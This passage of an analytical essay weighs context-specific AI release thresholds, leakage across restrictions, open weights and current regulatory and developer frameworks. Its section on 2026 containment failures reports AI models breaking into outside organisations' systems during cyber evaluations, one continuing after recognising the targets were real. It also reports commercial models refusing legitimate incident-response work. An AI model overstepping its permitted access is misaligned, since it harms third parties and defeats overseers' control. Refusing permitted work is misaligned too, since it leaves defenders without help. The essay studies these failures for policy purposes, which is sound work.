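Further testing within one context can also reveal more than earlier testing did. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. An evaluator who raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million, then 20 million, would have seen no completed attack and might have stopped just before the result changed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrower cyber tasks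 only when they had 10 million tokens or more.

The gains did level off on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, where every model's score stopped rising within its usual token limit. AISI suggests that a larger limit helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The stopping rule is therefore safer for health advice than for hacking.

The assumption of a fixed cost is doubtful too. In cyber and software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to how long the task takes a person. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, one attempt with 30 million tokens costs $90, and 5,300 attempts cost $477,000. According to the FAR.AI talk, the cost of running a given capability usually falls soon after it first appears, so an expensive test today can show what many people will be able to do later, even if few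 attackers could afford such attempts now.

### Who writes the distinctions and who applies them

Lawmakers face a similar choice about how precisely to write laws. In *Rules versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares rules, whose content is set before people act, with standards, whose content is set afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards usually cost more for people to interpret when deciding how to act and for courts to apply.

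For AI, much of the cost of interpretation falls on deployers, the companies that build a model into their own products or use it in their work. Suppose a developer could write precise conditions for a context for $500,000, and each deployer would then spend $1,000 checking that it met them. A general instruction to deploy the system only where it is safe would cost the developer $50,000, but each deployer would spend $10,000 on its own assessment. The precise conditions are cheaper overall if there are more than 50 deployers. With five, they would cost $505,000 in total, compared with $100,000 for the general instruction.

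This suggests that a developer should assess common contexts in detail and leave rare ones to deployers under a general standard. However, the developer pays to write the precise conditions while deployers receive most of the savings, so it may write too few unless it can charge deployers for the work or a regulator requires it.

Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question from timing. A rule can set one speed limit for everyone or a different one for each type of vehicle, and a court applying a standard can consider few circumstances or many. Simple laws tend to forbid some harmless acts and permit some harmful ones. More detail can correct this only if people learn the distinctions and follow them. This condition matters for the trade-off Kaplow later modelled in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Rules*.

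Suppose a new distinction would gain 0.25 per use, but users must spend effort worth 0.5 each time to work out which class a request belongs to. The distinction then loses 0.25 per use, even before counting the resources spent on the assessment. Users may also decide not to learn the distinction. A user who benefits from a system and bears none of the harm has no reason to find out which context she is in, unless she faces a penalty for getting it wrong. A hosted service can avoid both problems by sorting requests automatically, so that the developer does the work and users don't need to know the rule.

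A regulator may also have reason to wait before setting precise requirements. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) considers a regulator that doesn't know how much compliance would cost. If it lets companies act first, it can infer their costs from what they do and set more suitable requirements. Companies that guessed wrong then have to pay to adjust, so waiting works best when costs are very uncertain and adjustment is cheap.

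Two features of AI weaken the case for waiting. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and a large company can choose its early actions to influence the eventual standard, for example by adopting few safeguards so that they seem expensive. Later adjustment may also be impossible, for example once a developer has published a model's weights.

### Merging contexts without loss

An assessor can avoid much of this work by merging contexts that call for the same decision. In *Ideal Abstractions for Decision-Focused Learning*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) test whether two outcomes can be merged by comparing the lowest expected loss a decision-maker can achieve before and after the merge. If the loss stays the same, the two outcomes are equivalent for that decision. Otherwise, the increase measures how much merging them worsens the decision. Their algorithm repeatedly merges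 the pair with the smallest increase.

Under the test, an assessor can merge a group of contexts without loss if at least one release option is best in all of them. The contexts needn't be equally safe. If drafting letters has a net benefit of 8 and drafting contracts 3, and the only options are to release or withhold, the developer should release the system for both.

Two contexts don't need to be distinguished if one option is best in both, even if one of them has other options that are just as good. Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, simulated an agent that had to colour squares on a three-by-three grid in three tasks. Every pattern that was best in the first task was also best in the second, which had other equally good patterns too. Because the model penalised adapting to each task, the agent used the first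 task's patterns for both and stopped distinguishing between them. It kept a separate set for the third task, where different patterns scored best.

Merging contexts with different best choices lowers the average score, as a simple example in the same paper shows. One action scores 1 in the first of two equally common tasks and 0 in the second, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.7 in both. An agent that tells the tasks apart averages 1, while one that doesn't should choose the third action and average 0.7, so telling them apart is worth at most 0.3. Requiring human approval in both A and B, instead of only in B, was a compromise of this kind.

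A lossless merger may not stay lossless. Suppose human approval becomes available for letters and contracts. It lowers the benefit by 1 in both contexts and reduces the harm by 5 in contracts, but not in letters. Approval would raise the net benefit of contracts from 3 to 7 and lower that of letters from 8 to 7, so the developer should now separate the two and require approval only for contracts. A regulator that limits total risk may also need separate estimates for merged contexts, since the total depends on how much each context is used.

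When Poli and colleagues merge outcomes into a class, they usually judge each option by the largest loss it would cause in any of those outcomes. A regulator could use the same rule to stop developers from hiding a dangerous context inside a large safe one. If a developer merged A and B, the regulator would treat every use as having B's harm of 90 and would close A as well as B. Merging two contexts with harms of 2 and 3 would leave both open.

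### Assessing coarsely before splitting

An assessor seldom knows before testing which contexts share a best choice. She can start with a few broad contexts and tests that need little computing, then test more thoroughly where the results could change a decision. Flash-HELM, a procedure that Hugging Face describes, compares language models this way. It gives every model a test that needs little computing and reserves the more demanding tests for the models that do best. On single-question benchmarks, researchers cut the computing needed by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking, but for agents they have managed only a factor of 2 to 3.5.

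The savings could be smaller still for release decisions. A small sample can rank models correctly and still miss rare failures, so the small-sample first stage should only guide further testing.

A simple formula shows where to look more closely. Take a context with a share w of all use and an estimated net benefit of m per use. Suppose a closer study would divide it into two equal halves, one worth m + d and the other m − d. If the developer can then release the system in one half only, the gain averaged over all use is

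gain = w × (d − |m|) ÷ 2 if d is greater than |m|, and 0 otherwise

where |m| is the distance of m from zero. The gain is largest when the context is common, the current verdict is close, and the two halves are very different.

Rare but severe harm needs a separate calculation, because the dangerous part may be much smaller than half. In the following example, each split costs 0.2:

| Context | Share of use | Net benefit per use | What a split might reveal | Expected gain |
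|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office drafting | 60% | 8 | Halves worth 12 and 4 | 0 |
| Legal advice | 30% | 1 | Halves worth 6 and −4 | 0.6 |
| Laboratory advice | 10% | 4 | A 10% chance that a tenth of uses lose 500 each | 0.5 |

(The figure of 4 for laboratory advice already includes the chance of large losses.)

The assessor should split legal advice because the verdict is close, and laboratory advice because the possible harm is large. She should not split office drafting, because the developer would release the system in both halves. Splitting only the first two contexts gives a net gain of 0.7, compared with 0.5 for splitting all three.

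In practice, the assessor could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the uses into a few contexts where harm would arise in different ways, and run inexpensive tests in each.
2. For each context, estimate what a closer study might reveal and how much the developer would gain by acting on it.
3. Pay first for the split with the largest gain relative to its cost, including any combination of distinctions that may matter only together.
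4. Update the estimates after each split, and stop when no remaining split or combination is worth its cost.

The second step is the weakest, because it requires an estimate of harm that nobody has yet observed. If the plausible range for a context is very wide, as it may be for laboratory advice, the developer can keep that context closed during the study. Its users then lose the benefit they would have had in the meantime.

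## Whether contexts can be kept apart

Withholding a system from a dangerous context reduces harm only if the developer can stop people from using it there. How reliably anyone can do this depends partly on whether the danger lies in the model itself or in the way people use it.

### The argument that safety depends on the setting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their argument about misuse has three premises and a conclusion:

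1. The same output can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another.
2. A model often cannot tell which setting it is in, because the person making the request can leave out whatever would reveal it.
3. A model that cannot tell the settings apart can only grant the request in all of them or refuse it in all of them.
4. Assessors must therefore judge the risk of misuse where people use the output, and most defences must lie outside the model.

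Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. Only the linked page is malicious, and the model that writes the text has no access to it. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all, including honest marketing. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses are a better defence, and they work whoever wrote the message. Disinformation raises the same difficulty, since a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

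Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should always refuse to produce them. Narayanan and Kapoor originally treated intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject consented. A model can avoid producing such images only by refusing to produce any intimate images. Many developers accept this restriction, but few would accept a model that refused to write emails.

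The argument is also weaker for harms other than misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents, and they accept that studying the model itself makes sense when the harm comes from wrong answers, such as bad legal or medical advice.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they extend the argument to an attacker who divides a campaign into tasks that are each harmless, so that only the attacker's own software contains the plan. Access to people's personal data could help a model judge their intentions better, but it would create new security risks. They concede that training a model to refuse can hinder casual attackers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they call attempts to stop the spread of AI brittle because such attempts rely on a single chokepoint. They prefer to distribute defences across society.

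This argument is a good reason to estimate risk separately for each context when setting release thresholds. But if a model can't distinguish context A from context B, the developer can't rely on the model's refusals to prevent use in B. The developer needs information that the model lacks, such as who the customer is and what the account has done over hundreds of requests. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it far easier to detect misuse afterwards from such records than to build safety into a model, and they see this as a possible safety advantage of hosted models over published ones. In 2024, developers had disclosed too little for outsiders to know how well their monitoring worked.

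### The argument that capabilities travel with the model

A model that can find weaknesses in a bank's network with the bank's permission can also find them without it. A limit on one context therefore works only as well as the developer's control over access. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the deployment, and that it is unhelpful to make blanket statements excluding either.

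One company's control over access may also achieve little if others offer the same capability. An article in Just Security argues that safeguards can work as a strategy only if they cover every model with the dangerous capability, including Chinese open-source models. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting access to one provider controls a capability at all, or only determines who can use it easily and who must look elsewhere.

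Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a recent test of whether contexts can be kept apart. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies when it announced the model on 7 April 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #165*, reports that unauthorised users from an online forum gained access anyway. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that the agencies no longer think anyone can confine AI's cyber capabilities to benign users.

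The two arguments are compatible, because harm can depend on the setting even though the capability is present in every setting. Whether a context-specific threshold works depends on how much of the forbidden use happens anyway.

### How much leakage a threshold can bear

Leakage is use of a system in a context for which the developer did not release it. In the example of contexts A and B, release in A alone earned 7.2, and release in B as well would lose 8. If a share L of the refused use in B happens anyway, then

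value of releasing in A alone = 7.2 − 8L

Withholding the system earns 0, so releasing it in A alone is better as long as L is below 90%. Even a weak barrier is enough here, because the developer would still gain 0.8 if four-fifths of the forbidden use got through.

This changes if the harm in B is 9,000 per use instead of 90. With perfect enforcement, the greater harm makes no difference, because none of it occurs. With leakage, the value of releasing in A alone becomes 7.2 − 899L, so L must stay below about 0.8%. In general,

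largest acceptable L = net gain in the open contexts ÷ net loss from fully opening the closed ones

The amount of leakage that is acceptable under a context-specific threshold therefore depends on how severe the harm is, and for the most severe harms, a limit on one context is in effect a limit on the whole system. At the system's present value of 8 per use in A, a developer that can't reduce leakage below 1% should withhold the whole system once the harm in B exceeds 7,210 per use.

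Enforcement can also fail by refusing harmless requests in A. Suppose a developer can choose between two filters. The loose one refuses 5% of use in A and lets through 20% of use in B, while the strict one refuses 40% in A and lets through 2% in B.

| Harm per use in B | Largest acceptable L, with no wrongful refusals | Value with loose filter | Value with strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 5.24 | 4.16 |
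| 900 | 8.1% | −10.96 | 2.54 |
| 9,000 | 0.8% | −172.96 | −13.66 |

The loose filter is better when the harm is 90. At 900, only the strict filter is better than withholding the system, and at 9,000 neither is.

These figures assume that leaked use is as harmful as other use in B, but the people most determined to get past a restriction may be the most dangerous. Suppose honest security testers account for nine-tenths of use in B and do no harm, while criminals account for the other tenth and cause a harm of 900 per use, so the average is still 90. If a restriction stops all the testers and half the criminals, 5% of the refused use leaks, but it carries half of the harm. The simple formula would put the value of releasing in A at 6.8, while the true value is 2.75.

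If all the criminals got through, the restriction would exclude only honest users, and the loss would be 1.7, compared with 0.8 from releasing the system everywhere. A developer should therefore measure the share of harm that gets past the restriction, as well as the share of requests.

A filter's success rate on single requests can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a filter stops 99% of forbidden requests. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, if the attempts are independent. If the developer closes the account after ten refusals, the chance falls to about 10%, although the person may be able to open another account. When one success is enough to cause harm, as when someone obtains a single dangerous piece of information, the developer needs to know what share of people get through at least once.

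As with other harms, the developer should count only what the release adds, which Narayanan and Kapoor call its marginal risk. With a harm of 9,000 in B, leakage of 5% would normally rule out release. But if nine-tenths of the harm from leakage would occur anyway because people would use a competitor's model, only 0.5 percentage points count against the release, and the value of releasing in A is about 2.7.

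This comparison is reasonable for one decision but dangerous as a general policy, because every developer could cite the others' models as a reason not to restrict its own. Its result also changes as models improve. In 2024, two years before Mythos Preview, Narayanan and Kapoor cited work that found a low marginal risk from open models in automated detection of software flaws.

### Failures of containment in 2026

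Developers often treat their own testing as a separate context, where they can remove safeguards because nobody outside should be affected. In July 2026, two companies disclosed that this separation had failed.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken in during an internal evaluation of their cyber capabilities. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release.

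Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six runs, the earliest in April. The instructions for each test stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not detected the activity.

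Six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, would be a low leakage rate for many contexts, but it is a poor guide to the risk in the next test. The runs do not fail independently, because one wrong setting can expose many of them at once.

Both companies had switched off safeguards used in their public products to measure the models' full capabilities, which made containment much more important than it would be for a product. In its own analysis after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions used for ChatGPT. If removing those protections makes dangerous behaviour 100 times as likely, containment must fail 100 times less often to keep the expected harm the same. OpenAI also concluded from this analysis that its current monitoring would have raised an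 alarm more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

The Anthropic incidents support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a model may be unable to tell what setting it is in. The instructions described a simulation, where the same actions would have been harmless. The three models also responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. One recognised that they were real and continued, another wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, but they are enough to show that a developer should not rely on a model to recognise when it has left its permitted context.

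Experts disagree about the lesson of the OpenAI incident. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices could have prevented it, and that talk of rogue machines distracts from the company's responsibility. Joshua Saxe, who previously worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that companies have run such tests for years, but that the models have become powerful enough for failures to reach real systems.

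Both may be right, because stronger models make poor containment more dangerous. In either case, a company should reassess its test environment whenever the model's capabilities grow. Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer whom Ramesh (2026) cites in *When the sandbox won't hold*, would also require a new assessment each time the system acquires new capabilities during a long task.

The incidents are not evidence about customers with ordinary restricted access, because no customer moved from a permitted use to a forbidden one and the usual product safeguards were off. Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its own cases. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview is more relevant to restricted releases, but a report that some people gained access does not measure how much forbidden use got past the restrictions or how much harm it did.

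### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, L approaches 1 and the release is worth about −0.8, the same as releasing the system everywhere. Only an aggregate threshold can govern that single decision.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to publishing weights, in which the degree of openness depends on a model's demonstrated safety and its risk in context. The tiers can help a developer decide how openly to release a model, but nobody can contain the model after release, as CFG acknowledges in its summary of the report.

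Safeguards in a published model can still deter people who lack the skill or patience to remove them, but less so if someone else has already removed them. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* cites the security company ThreatDown, which counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their publishers described as "guardrail-free". People had downloaded these models 22 million times in 30 days. The figures come from a company that sells security products, and a download is not evidence of misuse.

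Open-weight models also limit what a hosted system's developer can achieve by closing a context. AISI reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. A developer that closes B perfectly may therefore keep a cyber capability from determined attackers for only a few months. After that, much of the harm in B may occur whatever the developer decides, and the reason to keep B closed is that it still stops people who would not or could not switch to another model.

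### Whom withholding delays

The value of that delay depends on who has to wait. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey models a laboratory with a system useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can offer only controlled access, give selected defenders early access before publishing the weights, immediately publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions.

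If the laboratory restricts access, other people look for substitutes. They might develop their own model, steal the weights or use a foreign one. Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute, at a rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ. If the system would give a group a capability q, immediate release adds on average

capability added at time t = q × e^(−λt)

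The exponential term is the probability that the group would still have no substitute at time t. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. Casual attackers have almost no other route to the capability, so their rate is close to zero. If the system is equally useful to everyone, with q = 1, the results after one year are:

| | Sophisticated attackers | Defenders | Casual attackers |
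|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a substitute | 1.05 years | 1.43 years | Very long |
| Chance of having one within a year | 61% | 50% | About 0% |
| Capability added by release | 0.39 | 0.50 | About 1 |

Withholding the system delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers here, because the attackers find substitutes faster. With substitution rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, the result reverses, and release adds 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders.

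Commey does not conclude that faster attackers justify release. In the example, release helps casual attackers most, and no one can recall the weights if the harm is worse than expected. Even if a hostile state already has an equivalent model, control may be worthwhile if it prevents enough casual misuse and lasting harm to outweigh what defenders lose.

Giving defenders early access helps only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the laboratory publishes the weights. If defenders do this at a rate μ and the early-access period lasts τ years, the chance of success is

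μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' rate. If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, a one-year period succeeds only 11% of the time. Extending it indefinitely would raise the chance only to one in nine. A long exclusive period is not useful if the defenders are slow.

With Commey's baseline values, the best policy is to give defenders early access for 1.72 years. Immediate publication with safeguards is a close second, and controlled access is third. He then tested 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

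These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. Its share also rose from 2.5% in the quarter of the original combinations with the least casual misuse to 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Commey notes that no one has yet measured the waiting times for attackers and defenders, on which much of the argument depends.

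Restrictions hindered a defender during the response to the Hugging Face intrusion. The company's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, which refused because the requests contained real attack material. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own computers, which also kept sensitive records away from outside providers. This single case does not show how often such refusals happen.

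Commey suggests that providers could offer identified incident responders an emergency mode with separate workspaces, detailed logs and later review. This would open a narrow context for incident response within one that stays closed to everyone else. The provider would have to enforce this additional boundary, and an attacker could cross it with a responder's stolen login.

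## How current rules divide release decisions

Rules for narrow AI systems usually specify a context and then require evidence of how well the system performs in it. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance, so most rules for these models divide risk by type of harm.

| Rule | How it divides risk | What one decision covers |
|---|---|---|
| US approval of medical devices | By purpose and patient | One intended use |
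| California permits for driverless cars | By place, time, speed and weather | One set of operating conditions |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | By purpose | One system for its intended purpose |
| EU duties for the most capable models | By type of harm | The whole model |
| Developers' own frameworks | Mostly by type of harm | Usually the whole model, sometimes one group's access to it |

### Approval for a stated use

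US regulators approve a medical device for an intended use, meaning a particular purpose and group of patients. In April 2018, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that uses photographs of the retina to determine, without a doctor's interpretation, whether a patient should see an eye specialist. The authorisation covers people aged 22 or over who have diabetes but have not been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. It also specifies the camera that clinics must use.

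The maker tested the program on 900 patients in ten primary care offices. The targets were to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. Among the 819 patients with complete results, the program detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%. A limit on the overall error rate would have been easier to meet, because if a tenth of patients had the disease, a program that cleared everyone would be right 90% of the time.

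American doctors may generally use an authorised device in ways the FDA has not reviewed. The maker may not promote the device for those uses and usually needs a new authorisation to add them. Authorisation therefore controls what the maker sells more tightly than how doctors use it. This is easier to accept in medicine than elsewhere, because a doctor who goes beyond the authorised use knows the patient and is responsible for the decision.

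Driverless cars have stricter boundaries. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. In September 2021, California's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed the company Cruise to run a commercial service without drivers in parts of San Francisco. The cars could operate between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, and in weather no worse than light rain and light fog. Under the rules then in force, an applicant had to report its test miles, test methods and collisions, and certify that it had designed its cars so that they could not drive themselves outside the approved area.

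In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise's permits limited where and when its driverless cars could operate, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded by suspending the permits entirely. It said that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Both reasons applied beyond the site of the accident. A regulator can approve a system one context at a time and still need the power to withdraw it everywhere, because a failure in one context may reveal a fault that exists in all of them.

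### Two levels in EU law

The EU AI Act sets some rules by context and others for the whole system. Its duties for high-risk systems depend on what the system is used for. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that uses the same model to draft birthday greetings is not. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it and design it so that people can oversee it, although most of these duties have yet to take effect. A company that repurposes a general-purpose system to rank job applicants legally becomes the provider and takes on these duties.

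The duties for the most capable general-purpose models depend on the model itself instead. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm) if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, whoever the customers are. This division of labour makes sense because the company that ranks applicants knows how it uses the system but can't test whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

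The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Signatories must set out how they will judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable, normally by defining measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They may proceed only if they judge that each risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable.

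The developer must also leave a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin must cover changes after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that users get around. Suppose the limit for a risk is 10 and the estimate is 8. If the risk could grow by 20% after release and the tests may have missed a further 10%, the developer should compare the limit with 8 × 1.2 × 1.1, or about 10.6. This is above the limit, so the model fails.

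The Code requires a judgement of overall risk but gives no formula for it. It also lets developers express risks in different forms, such as a label of "moderate" for one and a range of probabilities and harms for another. Developers cannot add these together, so a developer could satisfy the Code on each risk and still have little basis for judging the overall risk.

### Developers' limits by type of harm

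Developers' own safety frameworks rest largely on what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, which require a company to respond in a certain way if a model reaches a certain capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, each area has two capability levels. Models at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm and must have safeguards before deployment. Models at the Critical level could open new routes and must also have safeguards during development.

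Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber limits of three companies:

| Framework | Cyber limit |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, High | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
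| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None |

OpenAI's limits describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's limit refers to the harm that would follow. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's limit, for example if few attackers had access to it. Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its framework in 2026. Anthropic had named cyberattacks as a possible category without settling a threshold, and it removed the category in version 3.0 of its policy. It continued to test for cyberattack capabilities but did not commit to particular safeguards for particular results.

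All three frameworks have changed or are changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept risks below acceptable levels. *Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, relies more on published Risk Reports, with provision for external review. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports but notes that they still depend largely on what the company says about itself, and warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI is rewriting its framework after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

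A capability limit is also hard to apply at the moment of release. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards although it had not established that the model needed them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model. OpenAI did not conclude that the model had reached that level until 1 September. Both companies acted on the possibility that a model had crossed the limit, which works as a rough safety margin, though nobody has to state how large it is.

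### What the frameworks leave out

Two assessments have examined how these frameworks turn separate findings into a decision. One, an April 2026 paper by Ziosi and colleagues, found that rules for accepting a model's overall risk are often absent or only implicit. The paper gives several reasons why such rules are hard to write. Cyberattacks cause mostly financial losses, biological weapons kill people, and manipulation may slowly reduce public trust, so the harms have no obvious common unit. The risks can also make each other worse, and combining them into one figure loses information about each.

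These difficulties do not justify having no rule. A developer that can't add two risks can still state whether one unacceptable risk is enough to block release, and what it will do when several risks are each just below their limits. Ziosi and colleagues also find that some companies stop release or development when a threshold is crossed, while others use the threshold to decide which safeguards to apply. Many companies leave out the safety margin that the EU's Code requires.

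The other assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, comes from the non-profit SaferAI. In December 2025, its researchers scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A framework that combined the best features of all 12 would have scored 54%.

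Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none stated a tolerance that combined severity with probability. OpenAI, for example, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but it does not give a clear probability either. Without a stated probability, an outsider can't tell whether a company would accept a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 1 million chance of such harm.

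The scores measure written commitments, so they could underrate a company with good unpublished practices and overrate one that breaks its promises. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard for a young field, and they scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which is no longer in force. SaferAI had helped to write one of the other frameworks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI worked on both assessments, so they are not fully independent. But the central finding about tolerance needs little judgement, since a reader can check whether a framework states a probability.

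### Two releases divided by user

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic divided access to their most capable models by user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model more widely as GPT-6 Astra, but limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group.

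Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two versions have different safeguards, so the company can offer the same capabilities to different users on different terms.

In both cases, the company assessed the model separately for each type of harm, then gave different users different access when it released the model. Assessing the whole model for cyber risk can show that some restriction is necessary, but not who should be exempt, because that depends on how well the company can tell honest users from attackers. MAIAM proposes using existing capability thresholds to assign tiers of access, which would save work but wouldn't settle who should be exempt.

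In the earlier example of contexts A and B, the developer would need to know how much criminal use its vetting keeps out, and this is the kind of figure that is missing. Suppose again that honest security testers account for nine-tenths of use in B and do no harm, while criminals account for the other tenth and cause a harm of 900 per use. Closing B to everyone, with perfect enforcement, leaves a value of 7.2 from context A. Vetting applicants and admitting all the honest testers would add 0.9, but admitting all the criminals as well would subtract 8.9. The vetting is therefore worthwhile only if it keeps out at least about 90% of criminal use.

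SaferAI's researchers found no framework that set a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a limit on how often attempts to bypass them succeed. OpenAI described its aims better than most, including resisting manipulation, monitoring use and restricting access to trusted users. But outsiders cannot tell from these aims how much criminal use would make the company withdraw access.

A Critical model also needs controls before anyone outside the company can use it. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. Constantin puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%. Rules that only divide access among customers would not cover the company's own test environments, where the July incidents began.

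### Judging risk against competitors

Some developers' frameworks also let a rival's conduct affect the safeguards they require. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds beyond competitors' models. Such a company may lower its safeguards if a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker ones.

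The argument for letting a company lower its safeguards in response to a rival is the same as for counting only the harm that a release adds. If people can get the same help from another model, refusing it inconveniences honest users and barely reduces the danger. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change, and remains more protective than the rival.

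Williams and colleagues show that the overall risk stays the same only if criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using the two together. Even then, the argument covers only misuse. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second model with the same fault will harm its own users, and total harm grows with the number of people exposed. The company also has to compare its safeguards with measures that its rival may keep secret, so it is likely to miss some and conclude too readily that the rival is less careful.

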